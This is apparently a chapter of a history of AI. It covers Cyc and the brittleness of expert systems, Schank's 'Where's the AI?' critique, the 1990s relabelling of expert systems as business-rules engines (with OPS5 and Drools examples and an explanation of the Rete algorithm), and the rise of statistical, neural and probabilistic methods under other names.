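Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum accepted that expert systems were brittle, but thought the cause was too little knowledge. Lenat had begun Cyc in 1984 to supply the missing knowledge. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) named brittleness and the amount of labor required as the main limits on large software, and gave expert systems as a recent example. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) made the general argument that brittleness came from a lack of knowledge.

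They began with the success of specialized knowledge. For one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, DENDRAL started with 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Rules about chemical bonds reduced the number to under 15 million, and rules for reading the mass spectrum reduced it to about 1.3 million. Basic chemistry and a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, then left only one structure. They wrote that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to match a competent practitioner on many practical tasks.

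Expert systems failed abruptly outside their specialties. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People also get worse outside their specialties, but more gradually, because they can use more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, remember other products from the same manufacturer, or switch it off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Breadth Hypothesis" was that intelligent behavior in unexpected situations often requires general knowledge or an analogy with a distant subject.

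They did not think connecting many expert systems would provide it. Suppose someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. People can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program would probably contain nothing about the plate, because its builders had simplified the factory to suit one task. Another program's builders would have simplified it differently, so the two programs would have little in common.

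Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that general knowledge came to about a million concepts. One calculation assumed 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 concepts each, which makes 900,000. Another, from Marvin Minsky, assumed four lasting memories an hour over the roughly 200,000 hours until adulthood, which makes 800,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a knowledge base of under a million entries to take a decade and about 200 person-years to build, and to cost $50 million.

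Lenat's team worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. For example, they inferred from a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal that the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal, and then, more generally, that the products of commercial processes are worth more than the materials. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn by reading and later by making discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that hand entry and reading might take about a decade each.

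Lenat and Feigenbaum disagreed with McCarthy about both the amount of work AI required and whether it needed new ideas. On a panel at the New York symposium, McCarthy had responded to Hubert Dreyfus's suggestion that AI might take 300 years by estimating that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500. He said the obstacle was a need for conceptual advances, not the time it would take to enter data. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that no sophisticated, unknown method of reasoning was necessary. They recognized that perception and movement might be exceptions, and proposed describing these activities in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people doing them. Such descriptions might help a program understand a story about catching a ball, but they would not help one of Brooks's robots do so.

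In the same paper, Feigenbaum, the leading defender of expert systems, now agreed with Schank and Bundy that most new ones taught researchers little about intelligence. He and Lenat thought that AI progressed through programs whose behavior could surprise their builders. Most work on expert systems did not qualify, because it used the computer as "an engineering workhorse". They called the whole technology a "local maximum", a peak that AI would have to leave to reach a higher one. Feigenbaum still considered the programs AI, as shown by the paper's statement that DENDRAL had "exhibited intelligence".

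### Smith's answer and what became of Cyc

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in the same volume as a longer version of their paper and Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*. Smith complained that they went straight from a few grand hypotheses to the details of data entry, skipping the questions in between, such as what it takes for a symbol in a computer to be about something in the world. He thought the meaning of a representation depended partly on how a system used it and on the circumstances, so typing in a million entries might not give the machine a million pieces of knowledge.

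MYCIN could largely avoid this problem because a physician connected its symbols to a particular patient. Cyc was supposed to work without such close help, so Smith's objection was much more serious for Cyc. He had identified a gap in the argument but had not proved that the project would fail. As Lenat and Feigenbaum said, the way to find out was to build the knowledge base.

By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) put the work since 1984 at a hundred person-years. Communications of the ACM gives much larger figures, 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the project's industrial sponsor. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since 400 people would complete a hundred person-years of work in three months. The larger figures may describe the whole sponsoring consortium.

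The consortium transferred Cyc to a private company in 1994, and the knowledge base eventually grew to 30 million rules. In *Cyc*, a critical history, Liu puts the project's total over forty years at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labor Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted, although the knowledge base also grew much larger than they had planned. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

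Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was supposed to give the chain of reasoning behind each selection, similar to what MYCIN had offered forty years earlier.

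The project's supporters still considered that kind of explanation its great advantage. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus argued that people could check every step and trace the source of every fact. They also explained that the engineering had been difficult because a language that can express beliefs, hopes, exceptions and fine distinctions in meaning makes general-purpose inference very slow. For example, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, but the first means that one person is king to every Swede, and the second means that each Swede has some mother, usually a different one. Lenat and Marcus reported that Cyc could reason in such a language quickly enough for practical use.

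Cyc remained brittle despite its breadth. According to the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), questions in ordinary language never quite matched Cyc's precise concepts, and developers found the system too complex to understand and use easily. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) reported that Cyc had more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules, but concluded that this line of research had not produced an AI system with robust, general common sense. It attributed this to a focus on knowledge that neglected other parts of common sense. This supports McCarthy's view that the problem was partly conceptual.

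Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that programs needed far more general knowledge, but they seem to have been wrong about how to provide it. They thought people would have to enter a large stock of knowledge by hand before a program could learn much from text, and they dismissed hopes such as "If only our neural net were big enough." Large language models, which are very large neural networks, learned from text without a hand-built knowledge base like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) acknowledges that these models perform very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world, but notes that this knowledge is mostly implicit. It proposes a new shared resource of explicit knowledge, partly because developers still build such knowledge separately for each project.

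### Schank asks where the AI is

In 1991 Roger Schank faced doubts about whether his own programs were AI. He was now running an institute at Northwestern University that made educational software. Sponsors liked the prototypes, but some audiences kept asking, "Where's the AI?" This puzzled Schank, because he thought everything his group did was AI. He used the question as the title of an article and identified four ideas that people might have in mind when they asked it.

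Some expected a "magic bullet", a discovery that would make a machine intelligent without anyone having to represent knowledge in it. Schank attributed this view to strangers who wrote him letters, many venture capitalists, and possibly some neural network researchers. Others looked for an inference engine. A third group held what he called the "gee whiz" view, which counts a program as AI if no machine has done the task before, and stops counting it once people get used to it. Schank himself held the fourth view, that AI means a machine that learns. He admitted again that by this standard nobody had yet produced AI.

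Schank gave a commercial explanation for the second view. Expert systems researchers knew how to build custom software, but solving one customer's problem did not bring them much closer to solving the next one's. Venture capitalists wanted a company that could make one product and sell it 100,000 times, so they had the researchers sell shells, on the assumption that any programmer could build an expert system with the right tool. Buyers also wanted to know which part of the product was the AI, and sellers could point to the "inference engine".

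Schank thought this was the wrong part, because the engine was fairly simple. For him, the AI lay in studying how experts in a field reasoned, deciding what was important, and finding a way to represent it, and a shell left all this to the customer. Some companies tried to train their customers as knowledge engineers in a few weeks, but Schank had taught AI to excellent graduate students for years and found that some never understood it.

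Schank's account fits the later history of the market. Communications of the ACM also concludes that most customers struggled to develop the skills needed to use the products effectively. But he offered no documents, named no investors, and introduced part of the story with "I suspect". He had also founded an AI company in 1982. Investors did not invent the separate inference engine, since MYCIN had one before the boom. His explanation is more convincing about why companies advertised the engine than about why researchers built it.

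He had also softened his position since Austin. He now wrote that some expert systems might well have been AI, but that few of those built with commercial inference engines were likely to be, unless AI had come to include programs that applied existing AI ideas to something people wanted. He thought the definition was changing in this way.

### Ten spoken digits

Schank then said that AI researchers had used an unwritten test among themselves, asking whether a method would "scale up" from a few examples to the larger problem behind them.

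When Schank arrived at Yale in 1974, people told him that a junior faculty member there worked in AI. The man had written a program that recognized the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing the sound with a stored prototype of each number and choosing the closest match. As far as Schank could tell, it worked. But recognizing any English word this way would require hundreds of thousands of prototypes, and the man had not considered anything beyond his ten, so Schank decided that the man was not working in AI.

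This is a clear case of exclusion, but Schank admitted that it rested on a guess. In 1974 he thought that speech recognition needed a theory of how people use context to predict what they will hear. By 1991 he could imagine a program that stored every English word and compared them, and he wasn't sure whether to call it AI. Speech recognition later advanced mainly through statistical methods, so the theory he had preferred was not the only route.

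Schank's treatment of SHRDLU shows that the test could not have been the whole standard. By his count, SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversations about blocks, worked on 31 sentences. A programmer could have imitated it in a day by storing those sentences and their responses. People called it AI because they believed it worked in the right way and would handle many more sentences. Schank had predicted that it would not, but he never said it was not AI. He thought it contained AI ideas, although incorrect ones.

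Schank had expected both methods to fail at a larger scale, yet he excluded only one of the two researchers from AI. Winograd was trying to solve the general problem of understanding language, while the colleague at Yale was trying to recognize ten words. Schank's test therefore depended on a researcher's aims and ideas as much as on a program's prospects. That is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it means that whether a finished program counts as AI depends on a guess about the future or on what its developer had in mind.

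Expert systems do moderately well on the test. XCON far outgrew its prototype, and MYCIN's inference engine worked for a second branch of medicine. But they do badly if scaling up means combining many specialties into something like general intelligence, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had acknowledged.

### Thirty person-years on bank messages

In his article, Schank's strongest evidence against a narrow definition of AI came from his own laboratory. In 1976, his students built SAM, a slow program that could summarize and answer questions about a few newspaper stories. Nobody asked where the AI was, because nobody had seen anything like it. FRUMP, which followed in 1978, looked only for the gist of a story. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly 75 percent of the stories about them.

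A branch of the Defense Department wanted to use FRUMP for a real task. Schank's university laboratory had to hire people to enter more knowledge, and after a year the program was only slightly more robust. The sponsor was annoyed, and Schank was uneasy about spending research money on a product. At the time, he thought doing AI meant building theories of the mind and programs that illustrated them.

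By 1982 Schank had decided that the field had to produce something that worked. That year he started his company, Cognitive Systems, and, by his own recollection, ran a conference panel on the AI winter that inflated expectations were likely to cause. FRUMP was supposed to be the company's product, but the company ended up building ATRANS, which read messages about international money transfers between banks. The messages all had very similar content, so this was a much narrower problem than reading the news. ATRANS still took about 30 person-years, in addition to the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP.

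ATRANS succeeded, and in 1991 several international banks were using it and the Coast Guard had a version. Participants at a Defense Department meeting around 1988 could name only three AI programs in use for defense, and ATRANS was one of them. But the company's programmers had spent much of their time on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. Schank wrote that they too asked where the AI was, and that they could justifiably have complained that they had come to do AI and were not doing it.

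Schank concluded that AI was one percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and that making it work might mean "using our own definitions, not doing AI at all". This undermines one of the usual reasons for excluding expert systems. If a program that Schank considered real AI was almost all routine engineering, then XCON's routine engineering does not show that it was something else. A critic would have to object to XCON's ideas instead, as Schank did when he denied that fixed rules could model an expert who learns from every case.

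Schank's view of research had also changed. In 1984 he had worried that students would think a doctorate meant building another expert system, but in 1991 he complained that AI kept producing researchers instead of builders. He warned that the field might create a generation of "computationally sophisticated philosophers" working on small problems for programs that nobody would write. In the abstract of the published version, he called for programs that handle hundreds or thousands of examples and serve a real purpose. He even agreed with the companies that sold expert system shells that AI needed reusable tools, so that each new system would be easier to build than the last. But he wrote that "they just put the wrong stuff in the shell", which he thought should have come with expert knowledge already inside.

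## 1982 to 2005: the same work under other names

The market for shells was already collapsing in 1991, when Schank complained that companies had put the wrong things in their shells. Some people who had built expert systems kept doing similar work under new names. Other researchers were using quite different methods, and had either dropped the name "AI" or never adopted it. A count of AI companies or of books that mention AI misses both groups, so for each new name we need to ask whether the programs had changed too.

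### How far AI declined

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made the most visible retreat. In 1984 Drew McDermott's worst case for AI had included autonomous vehicles that failed to roll, and at the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle. Thomas Haigh, citing a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, writes in Communications of the ACM that speech recognition had gone well but other parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative had disappointed, and budget cuts added to the pressure. The agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing, which mostly meant numerical calculation.

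DARPA still paid for some AI. In 2018, Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems, which built military systems, told the Computer History Museum about a 1989 discussion of whether to end that funding entirely. People pointed to a logistics application that had supposedly saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. McCune was recalling this almost three decades later and did not explain how the savings were calculated.

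Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The decline is good evidence that the boom ended, but attendance is a poor measure of research, because many attendees in the mid-1980s were business people who came for the tutorials and exhibits.

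Word counts have a different weakness. They can fall when companies abandon their expert systems, but also when companies keep the systems and call them something else. In Google's large collection of scanned books, "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" both became much rarer during the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak.

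University teaching held up much better. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science, and in 1991 the ACM recommended that every computer science student have nine hours of lectures on them. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, although grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers. He also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The decline was therefore mainly in American and British money and public interest, and was most severe in the software industry.

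### Why the companies failed, according to their founders

In 2018 the Computer History Museum asked a group of expert systems veterans why their industry had not lasted. The moderator, Burton Grad, compared expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies came out of research laboratories and went on sale at about the same time, but databases made Oracle one of the world's largest software companies. Haigh, who attended, was surprised to learn that most of the expert systems companies had found real customers and grown to annual revenues of perhaps $10 million to $30 million before they ran into trouble.

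Brad Allen of Inference said his company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its shell, ART. He now considered this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters and government money had distorted the companies' idea of the market. After trying the software, those customers decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

Several founders blamed the difficulty of obtaining knowledge. In 1987 Feigenbaum had asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what to tell people at home about Japan's experience with expert systems, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." But the companies had mostly sold inference engines. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said. Lenat, who had advised Inference, recalled that customers usually began by turning off ART's more advanced features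 because they did not understand them.

Knowledge also went out of date. The Digital Equipment Corporation kept changing its products, so XCON needed maintenance, which Feigenbaum put at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. The companies had also sold mainly to corporate research groups, while the departments that ran a corporation's everyday computers were afraid of anything new. At Shell, the manager of such a department thought Feigenbaum's group was crazy to suggest installing Lisp on the department's machines.

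Some applications did pay. Denny Brown described a program that Teknowledge helped to build for General Motors' finance company, which had only two people who could spot fraud or mismanagement in a car dealer's books. Shortly before the program was ready for testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. The developers ran the program on that dealer's old records, and it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. But Brown added that building such systems had required graduates of Stanford's master's program in AI.

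Feigenbaum also thought that the companies had been unable to attract first-rate managers, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, disagreed. The companies that sold cheaper tools for personal computers and mainframes had not come out of universities, yet they faded at about the same time, so he concluded that there had never been enough demand. Lenat and Peter Friedland rejected this. Harmon's comparison is a strong argument against blaming academic founders, but it fits well with the other explanations, since fewer companies will want a product that costs so much to fill with knowledge. These memories come from people with reputations to protect, but they concern price, skill and maintenance. Customers who stopped buying shells for such reasons were not judging whether expert systems were AI.

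### From "expert" to "knowledge-based"

Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that his group had begun replacing "expert system" with "knowledge-based system" by the mid-1980s and had made the change by the late 1980s or early 1990s. The new term lasted, and his Stanford laboratory was called the Knowledge Systems Laboratory. When Grad asked whether the newer systems used significantly different technology, Feigenbaum said he was not up to date enough to know.

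He did not say why the group changed its vocabulary. The group may have wanted to lower expectations, as the man at the 1984 conference did, or simply to name what Feigenbaum had always considered most important. The group dropped the word "expert", but he continued to call the work AI.

The magazine *IEEE Expert* also changed its title, becoming *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1998. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had launched it in 1986, at the height of the boom. The change is weak evidence of stigma, because the magazine covered more than rules and its editors may have chosen a broader title simply to match its contents.

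Some companies lost the AI label through a merger or a change of business. *AI memories* records that Aion, which sold a shell for IBM mainframes, merged with the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, which made software for querying databases in English. The merged company called itself Trinzic, dropping one of the industry's plainest uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence". IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to tools for object-oriented programming, a general way of organizing software, and Inference ended up selling customer relationship management systems. New descriptions of these two companies were accurate because their businesses had changed.

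### Whether Britain avoided the word "AI"

Britain's Alvey program, the government's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, used the phrase "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. According to the online introduction to the *Lighthill 1973 Report*, a research council meeting in September 1982 already had that phrase as its title, and its findings became the IKBS part of the program.

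Two accounts agree that the phrase was a way to avoid "AI" but disagree about who chose it. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had suffered most from Lighthill's report, blamed the Alvey officials and their academic advisers from outside AI. He wrote that they were so sensitive to Lighthill's criticism that they launched the program "in scrupulous avoidance" of the term. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) instead credits a group of leading AI academics, whom the program's director, Brian Oakley, nicknamed the "artificial intelligentsia". In this version, they wanted to rehabilitate their subject by 1981 without association with either Lighthill's review or the looser label "expert systems".

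Both accounts were written later, and Michie's explanation of the motive is partly a guess, since he wrote that the phrase was, "it may be", a device for funding software research without defending AI. But the program's contents support both accounts. IKBS included computer vision, speech and natural language as well as knowledge-based systems. People don't ordinarily classify computer vision under knowledge-based systems, so the phrase stood for AI as a whole.

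Michie thought the substitute name, adopted for protection, also influenced what the program paid for. Researchers could justify planning and search as operations research, and could justify logic programming without mentioning AI. Machine learning was harder to fit in, and he says private and commercial money had to rescue some of it. Still, the name seems to have misled few people about the subject. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, the consultant Erik Arnold evaluated the IKBS program at the end of the 1980s and judged it a big success in reviving the fortunes of artificial intelligence in Britain.

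### One rule in two kinds of software

The best-documented renaming was in business software. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that people in the 1980s used "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process by applying encoded rules, and that in the 1990s the industry rebranded the same basic idea as "business logic". The products became known as business-rules engines. *AI memories* likewise says that a rules engine is what people used to call an expert system shell or an inference engine.

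A simple rule shows how little had changed. Suppose that a company wants to hold any new order worth more than $1,000 if the customer's account is overdue. In OPS5, the rule language of the early 1980s in which XCON came to be written, a programmer could express it like this:

```
(P HoldOrder
   (Order    ^Status New  ^Total > 1000  ^Customer <c>)
   (Customer ^Name <c>  ^Account Overdue)
   -->
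   (MODIFY 1 ^Status Held))
```

In Drools, a business-rules engine of the 2000s, the rule would look like this:

```
rule "Hold order"
when
    $o : Order( status == "new", total > 1000, $c : customer )
    Customer( name == $c, account == "overdue" )
then
    modify( $o ) { setStatus( "held" ) }
end
```

The two versions have the same parts but different punctuation. Each describes an order and a customer, uses a variable (`<c>` or `$c`) to require that the order belong to that customer, and then changes the order's status. Both engines keep the current facts in what their developers call "working memory". Rules that are ready to run go into a "conflict set" in OPS5 and onto an "agenda" in Drools.

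Both engines also work by forward chaining, starting with the facts and running whatever rules apply. MYCIN's engine would have worked backward from the question of whether to hold the order, prompting for the account status when it needed it. Later versions of Drools could do that too.

### How the Rete algorithm matches rules to facts

The two engines are even more alike inside, because both use the Rete algorithm to find the rules that apply. Charles Forgy of Carnegie Mellon University first described it in 1974 and gave a full account in *Rete* (Forgy, 1982), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to make forward-chaining engines faster. Such an engine repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions hold, chooses one and carries out its action. Some programs spent more than nine-tenths of their running time finding the rules.

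The obvious method is to check every rule against every fact on each cycle. *The Rete Algorithm*, from the manual for another rules engine, Jess, puts the number of checks per cycle at roughly R × Fᴾ, where R is the number of rules, F the number of facts, and P the average number of conditions in a rule. With 500 rules of three conditions each and 200 facts, that is 500 × 200³, or four billion checks. Most of them are wasted, because one action usually changes only a few facts and nearly all the checks give the same results as before.

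Rete avoids the repetition by remembering earlier results. For the rule about overdue accounts, it works as follows:

1. Before the program runs, the engine turns the rule's conditions into a network of small tests. One branch checks whether a fact is an order, whether its status is "new", and whether its total is over $1,000. The other checks whether a fact is a customer and whether the account is overdue. The branches meet at a node that compares the customer named on the order with the name on the account. A final node stands for the whole rule.
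2. An order for $1,500 arrives from a customer named Lee. The engine sends it into the network with a plus sign, which marks an addition. The customer branch rejects it at once. It passes all three tests on the order branch and reaches the joining node, which has no customers to compare it with and stores it.
3. Lee's account arrives, marked overdue. It passes the tests on the customer branch, and the joining node compares it with the orders stored there. The names match, so the node sends the pair on to the final node, which adds the rule to the list of those ready to run.
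4. The engine selects the rule and changes the order's status to "held". It treats this as two events, the deletion of the old version of the order and the addition of a new one. The deletion travels down the same path with a minus sign and removes the stored copy. The new version fails the test for "new" and goes no further.

The engine does work only when something changes, and only along the branches that the change can reach, so it never searches through all its facts or all its rules. Rules with the same conditions share tests. Forgy's example was a pair of algebra rules, for simplifying 0 + x and 0 × x, which share everything up to the test of the operator. To gain this speed, the engine has to store many partial matches that may never become complete.

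This procedure does not depend on which field the rules come from, and Forgy expected it to be useful in other kinds of software. It became the basis of a generation of fast shells, including OPS5 and its descendant ART. The company Inference advertised ART as faster than products based on EMYCIN, partly because it used Rete. *AI memories* says the company began making this claim some time before it was true.

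Forgy himself moved from expert systems to business rules. In 2001 he co-founded RulesPower, which sold a business-rules engine based on Rete III, a newer version of his algorithm. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, bought the technology in 2005 for its own product, Blaze Advisor. In its announcement, Fair Isaac (2005) called Forgy a "business rules guru" and mentioned neither expert systems nor AI. It released a version of Blaze Advisor with Rete III built in in January 2006 (Fair Isaac, 2006). The company also came to own Neuron Data, the expert systems firm of Alain Rappaport, who had helped to organize AAAI's conference on applications.

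### What else had changed in business rules

In its undated *Isn’t the business rules hype just a re-labeling*, FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), which sold business-rules engines, addressed the suspicion that business rules were the "expert systems fiasco" under a new label. FICO said expert systems differed in four ways. They tried to solve a whole problem alone, whereas other software could call on a rules engine for one small decision. They also needed special computers and languages such as Lisp, came with ready-made rules that customers could hardly change, and lacked good tools for tracing, editing and controlling rules.

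The first two differences were real and commercially important, but they concern how the engine fits in with other software. FICO's third point describes some packaged products, but it is wrong about shells, which came with no rules, as Schank had complained. The fourth is partly right, though MYCIN could already show a physician which rule it was using and why. FICO did not list a new method of inference, and it acknowledged that customers could combine business rules to form an expert system.

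At the Computer History Museum, Harmon described a more substantial difference. He said the business rules vendors were the old expert systems vendors, who had spent the 1990s looking for something else to sell. But their customers were mostly banks and government agencies, including Wells Fargo, which had about 300 people working on rules. These customers took the rules from manuals and policies they already had, so they avoided the hardest part of knowledge engineering, which was drawing unspoken judgment out of a specialist. Harmon concluded that the results "weren't exactly expert systems".

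*The Rule Engine*, an early JBoss manual for Drools, described the product as using rules to implement an expert system, and expert systems as applied AI. In a later edition, JBoss wrote that it was technically incorrect to call such an engine an expert system. According to JBoss, the engine was a framework for building one, and the result would qualify only if it had a model of the subject and facilities for acquiring and explaining knowledge. This distinction is sensible and applies equally to EMYCIN and ART.

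The engines, then, had changed only in name. Whether a program built with one was still an expert system depended on where its rules came from. If a bank encoded a veteran loan officer's judgment, the program was an expert system, whatever the bank called it. A bank that encoded its discount policy was using the same engine for something simpler.

Some rule-based techniques became so ordinary that people stopped mentioning them. Feigenbaum recalled a tutorial in the mid-1980s at which visitors from Oracle listened until the afternoon coffee break and then said, "Oh, is that all you guys have?" They thought they could put it inside their own database. Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the program committee of AAAI's applications conference, told the Computer History Museum that papers there had gradually devoted less space to expert systems because the technique was no longer innovative.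 He said the writers did not mention using Fortran either. This is closer to reclassification than to renaming, although Smith was describing what the conference considered new rather than what counted as AI.

### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM's speech recognition group is a different case, because it used a new method and its work was not labeled AI to begin with. In the 1970s, ARPA funded speech recognition as part of AI. IBM was working on the same task, hoping to find a new market for its mainframes. But Haigh, drawing on research by the media scholar Xiaochang Li, writes in Communications of the ACM that people within IBM did not think of the group's work as AI.

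Most AI researchers believed that a program needed knowledge to handle language. A standard example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program apparently has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. The IBM group relied on counting instead, and its leader, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist.

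The group used a hidden Markov model, which treats the spoken words as a hidden sequence to infer from the sounds. It uses the probability that one word will follow another. Suppose that a speaker says "wheat" and then a word that could equally well be "flour" or "flower", so that each fits the sound with a probability of 0.5. If "flour" follows "wheat" 30 percent of the time in a large body of text and "flower" follows it 1 percent of the time, the scores are:

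flour: 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

flower: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

The program ranks "flour" ahead by 30 to 1 without any information about baking. A full system compares whole sequences of words in this way. The model used context without the theory of human prediction that Schank had once thought necessary.

Good estimates required a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although processing each sentence took a mainframe all night. The group extended its methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. At the end of the 1990s, people could buy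 dictation software such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking for a home computer.

In speech recognition, whether work counted as AI depended on the institution doing it. Raj Reddy's systems at Carnegie Mellon, which later contributed to his Turing Award, counted as AI, while IBM's more statistical approach to the same problem did not. The IBM work had never been called AI, so nobody had to expel the group, and it had nothing to rename. When the group's methods succeeded, AI as people then understood it got little of the credit.

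### Rules and weights learned from data

Michie's 1990 article describes a case in which the method changed but the name stayed the same. He thought companies had gone wrong by building expert systems through interviews, because people lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic. The Dreyfus brothers had concluded from much the same observation that rules could not capture expertise, but Michie concluded that the rules should come from rule induction instead. In this method, a program examines past cases and the decisions experts made about them, then works out rules that would reproduce those decisions.

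Michie reported that the world's largest expert system, which Brainware had installed for Siemens the year before, contained more than 30,000 rules and could not have been built from interviews. He added that every AI company he knew of that was making money used induction routinely. He was an advocate of induction and his report was not a survey, but it shows that people were still selling machine learning as "expert systems" in 1990.

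Similar techniques soon had an identity of their own. In 1989 Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro organized a workshop on "knowledge discovery in databases" at the main international AI conference, and by 1995 the subject had its own conference. Businesses mostly knew it as data mining. It used methods from statistics, database research and machine learning to find useful patterns in records that companies already held. Data mining was more than a new label, because it made up for something expert systems had lacked. *AI memories* lists their inability to use large amounts of data among the technical reasons the industry failed, along with the assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads.

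Neural networks had been outside mainstream AI since the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Training such networks had been the obstacle after Minsky and Papert's book. Their method, back-propagation, measures the error in the network's output and works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Bell Laboratories used such networks to read handwritten digits, at first for the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into machines that read checks.

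People generally promoted this work as machine learning, and Haigh gives two reasons in Communications of the ACM. First, the AI winter had left a stigma on the term "AI". Second, symbolic AI still dominated organizations such as AAAI, so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. From 1987 they had their own conference, on neural information processing systems. As late as 2011, when Michael Wooldridge invited machine learning specialists to help choose papers for the main European AI conference, few were interested. The second reason matters as much as the first, because researchers in whom the AI community had shown little interest for years had no AI label to give up.

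The separation that Wooldridge met between conferences was not complete, and the AI group at the University of Manchester had members on both sides of it. Haigh, then a student there, helped to write a profile of the group in 1994. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and its professor, David Brée, counted neural networks among AI's three "islands of success". Another member was so committed to logic that he thought AI should stand for "automated inference".

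### Computational intelligence

Most of these researchers just used another name, but James Bezdek, who worked on pattern recognition and fuzzy logic, wrote a definition that set his field apart from AI. In 1994 he proposed calling a system "computationally intelligent" if it deals only with numerical data, has a component that recognizes patterns, and does not use knowledge "in the AI sense". It should also begin to adapt, tolerate faults, and approach human speed and error rates.

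MYCIN fails this test because it depends on explicit medical knowledge. A neural network that learns to read digits from their pixels passes if it is fast and accurate enough. Feigenbaum and Bezdek therefore agreed that explicit knowledge distinguished AI, but disagreed about whether to build systems around it. Bezdek was also doing boundary-work, but to keep his own field separate from AI rather than to keep others out.

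Bezdek's definition did not fit the whole community that adopted the name. "Computational intelligence" usually covered neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and fuzzy systems. Many fuzzy systems contained if-then rules written by people, such as "if the room is warm, run the fan fast", where "warm" can be true to a degree. Such a rule looks very much like knowledge in the AI sense. The name lasted anyway, and in the early 2000s the IEEE's society for neural networks became its Computational Intelligence Society.

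### A new method under the old name

Meanwhile, AI researchers adopted probability. In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, they can show that several pieces of evidence share a source, and so avoid counting that source more than once.

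The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach within just a few years. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gave that approach special attention and neural networks one chapter of 27. It became the standard undergraduate textbook worldwide. The move to probability was a much greater change of method than the move from expert systems to business rules. Yet its leaders kept the name "artificial intelligence" during the worst years of the AI winter, so a name alone does not show how much the work changed.

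### How much rests on anecdote

John Markoff's October 2005 New York Times article is the best-known report that people avoided the term "artificial intelligence". He wrote that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers did so for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. JBoss also wrote, in the later edition of its manual, that AI "became an unpopular term" and that work continued more quietly under names such as machine learning, intelligent systems, and knowledge representation and reasoning.

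Neither statement is quite first-hand. Markoff was describing other people and did not say how many, and the Drools developers were summarizing a history they had mostly learned from books. The clearest first-hand witness is still the man at the 1984 conference who said his group was giving up the term. Feigenbaum also described a name change first-hand, but he changed "expert" and kept "AI". Michie and Policy@Manchester both attribute the motive to somebody else.

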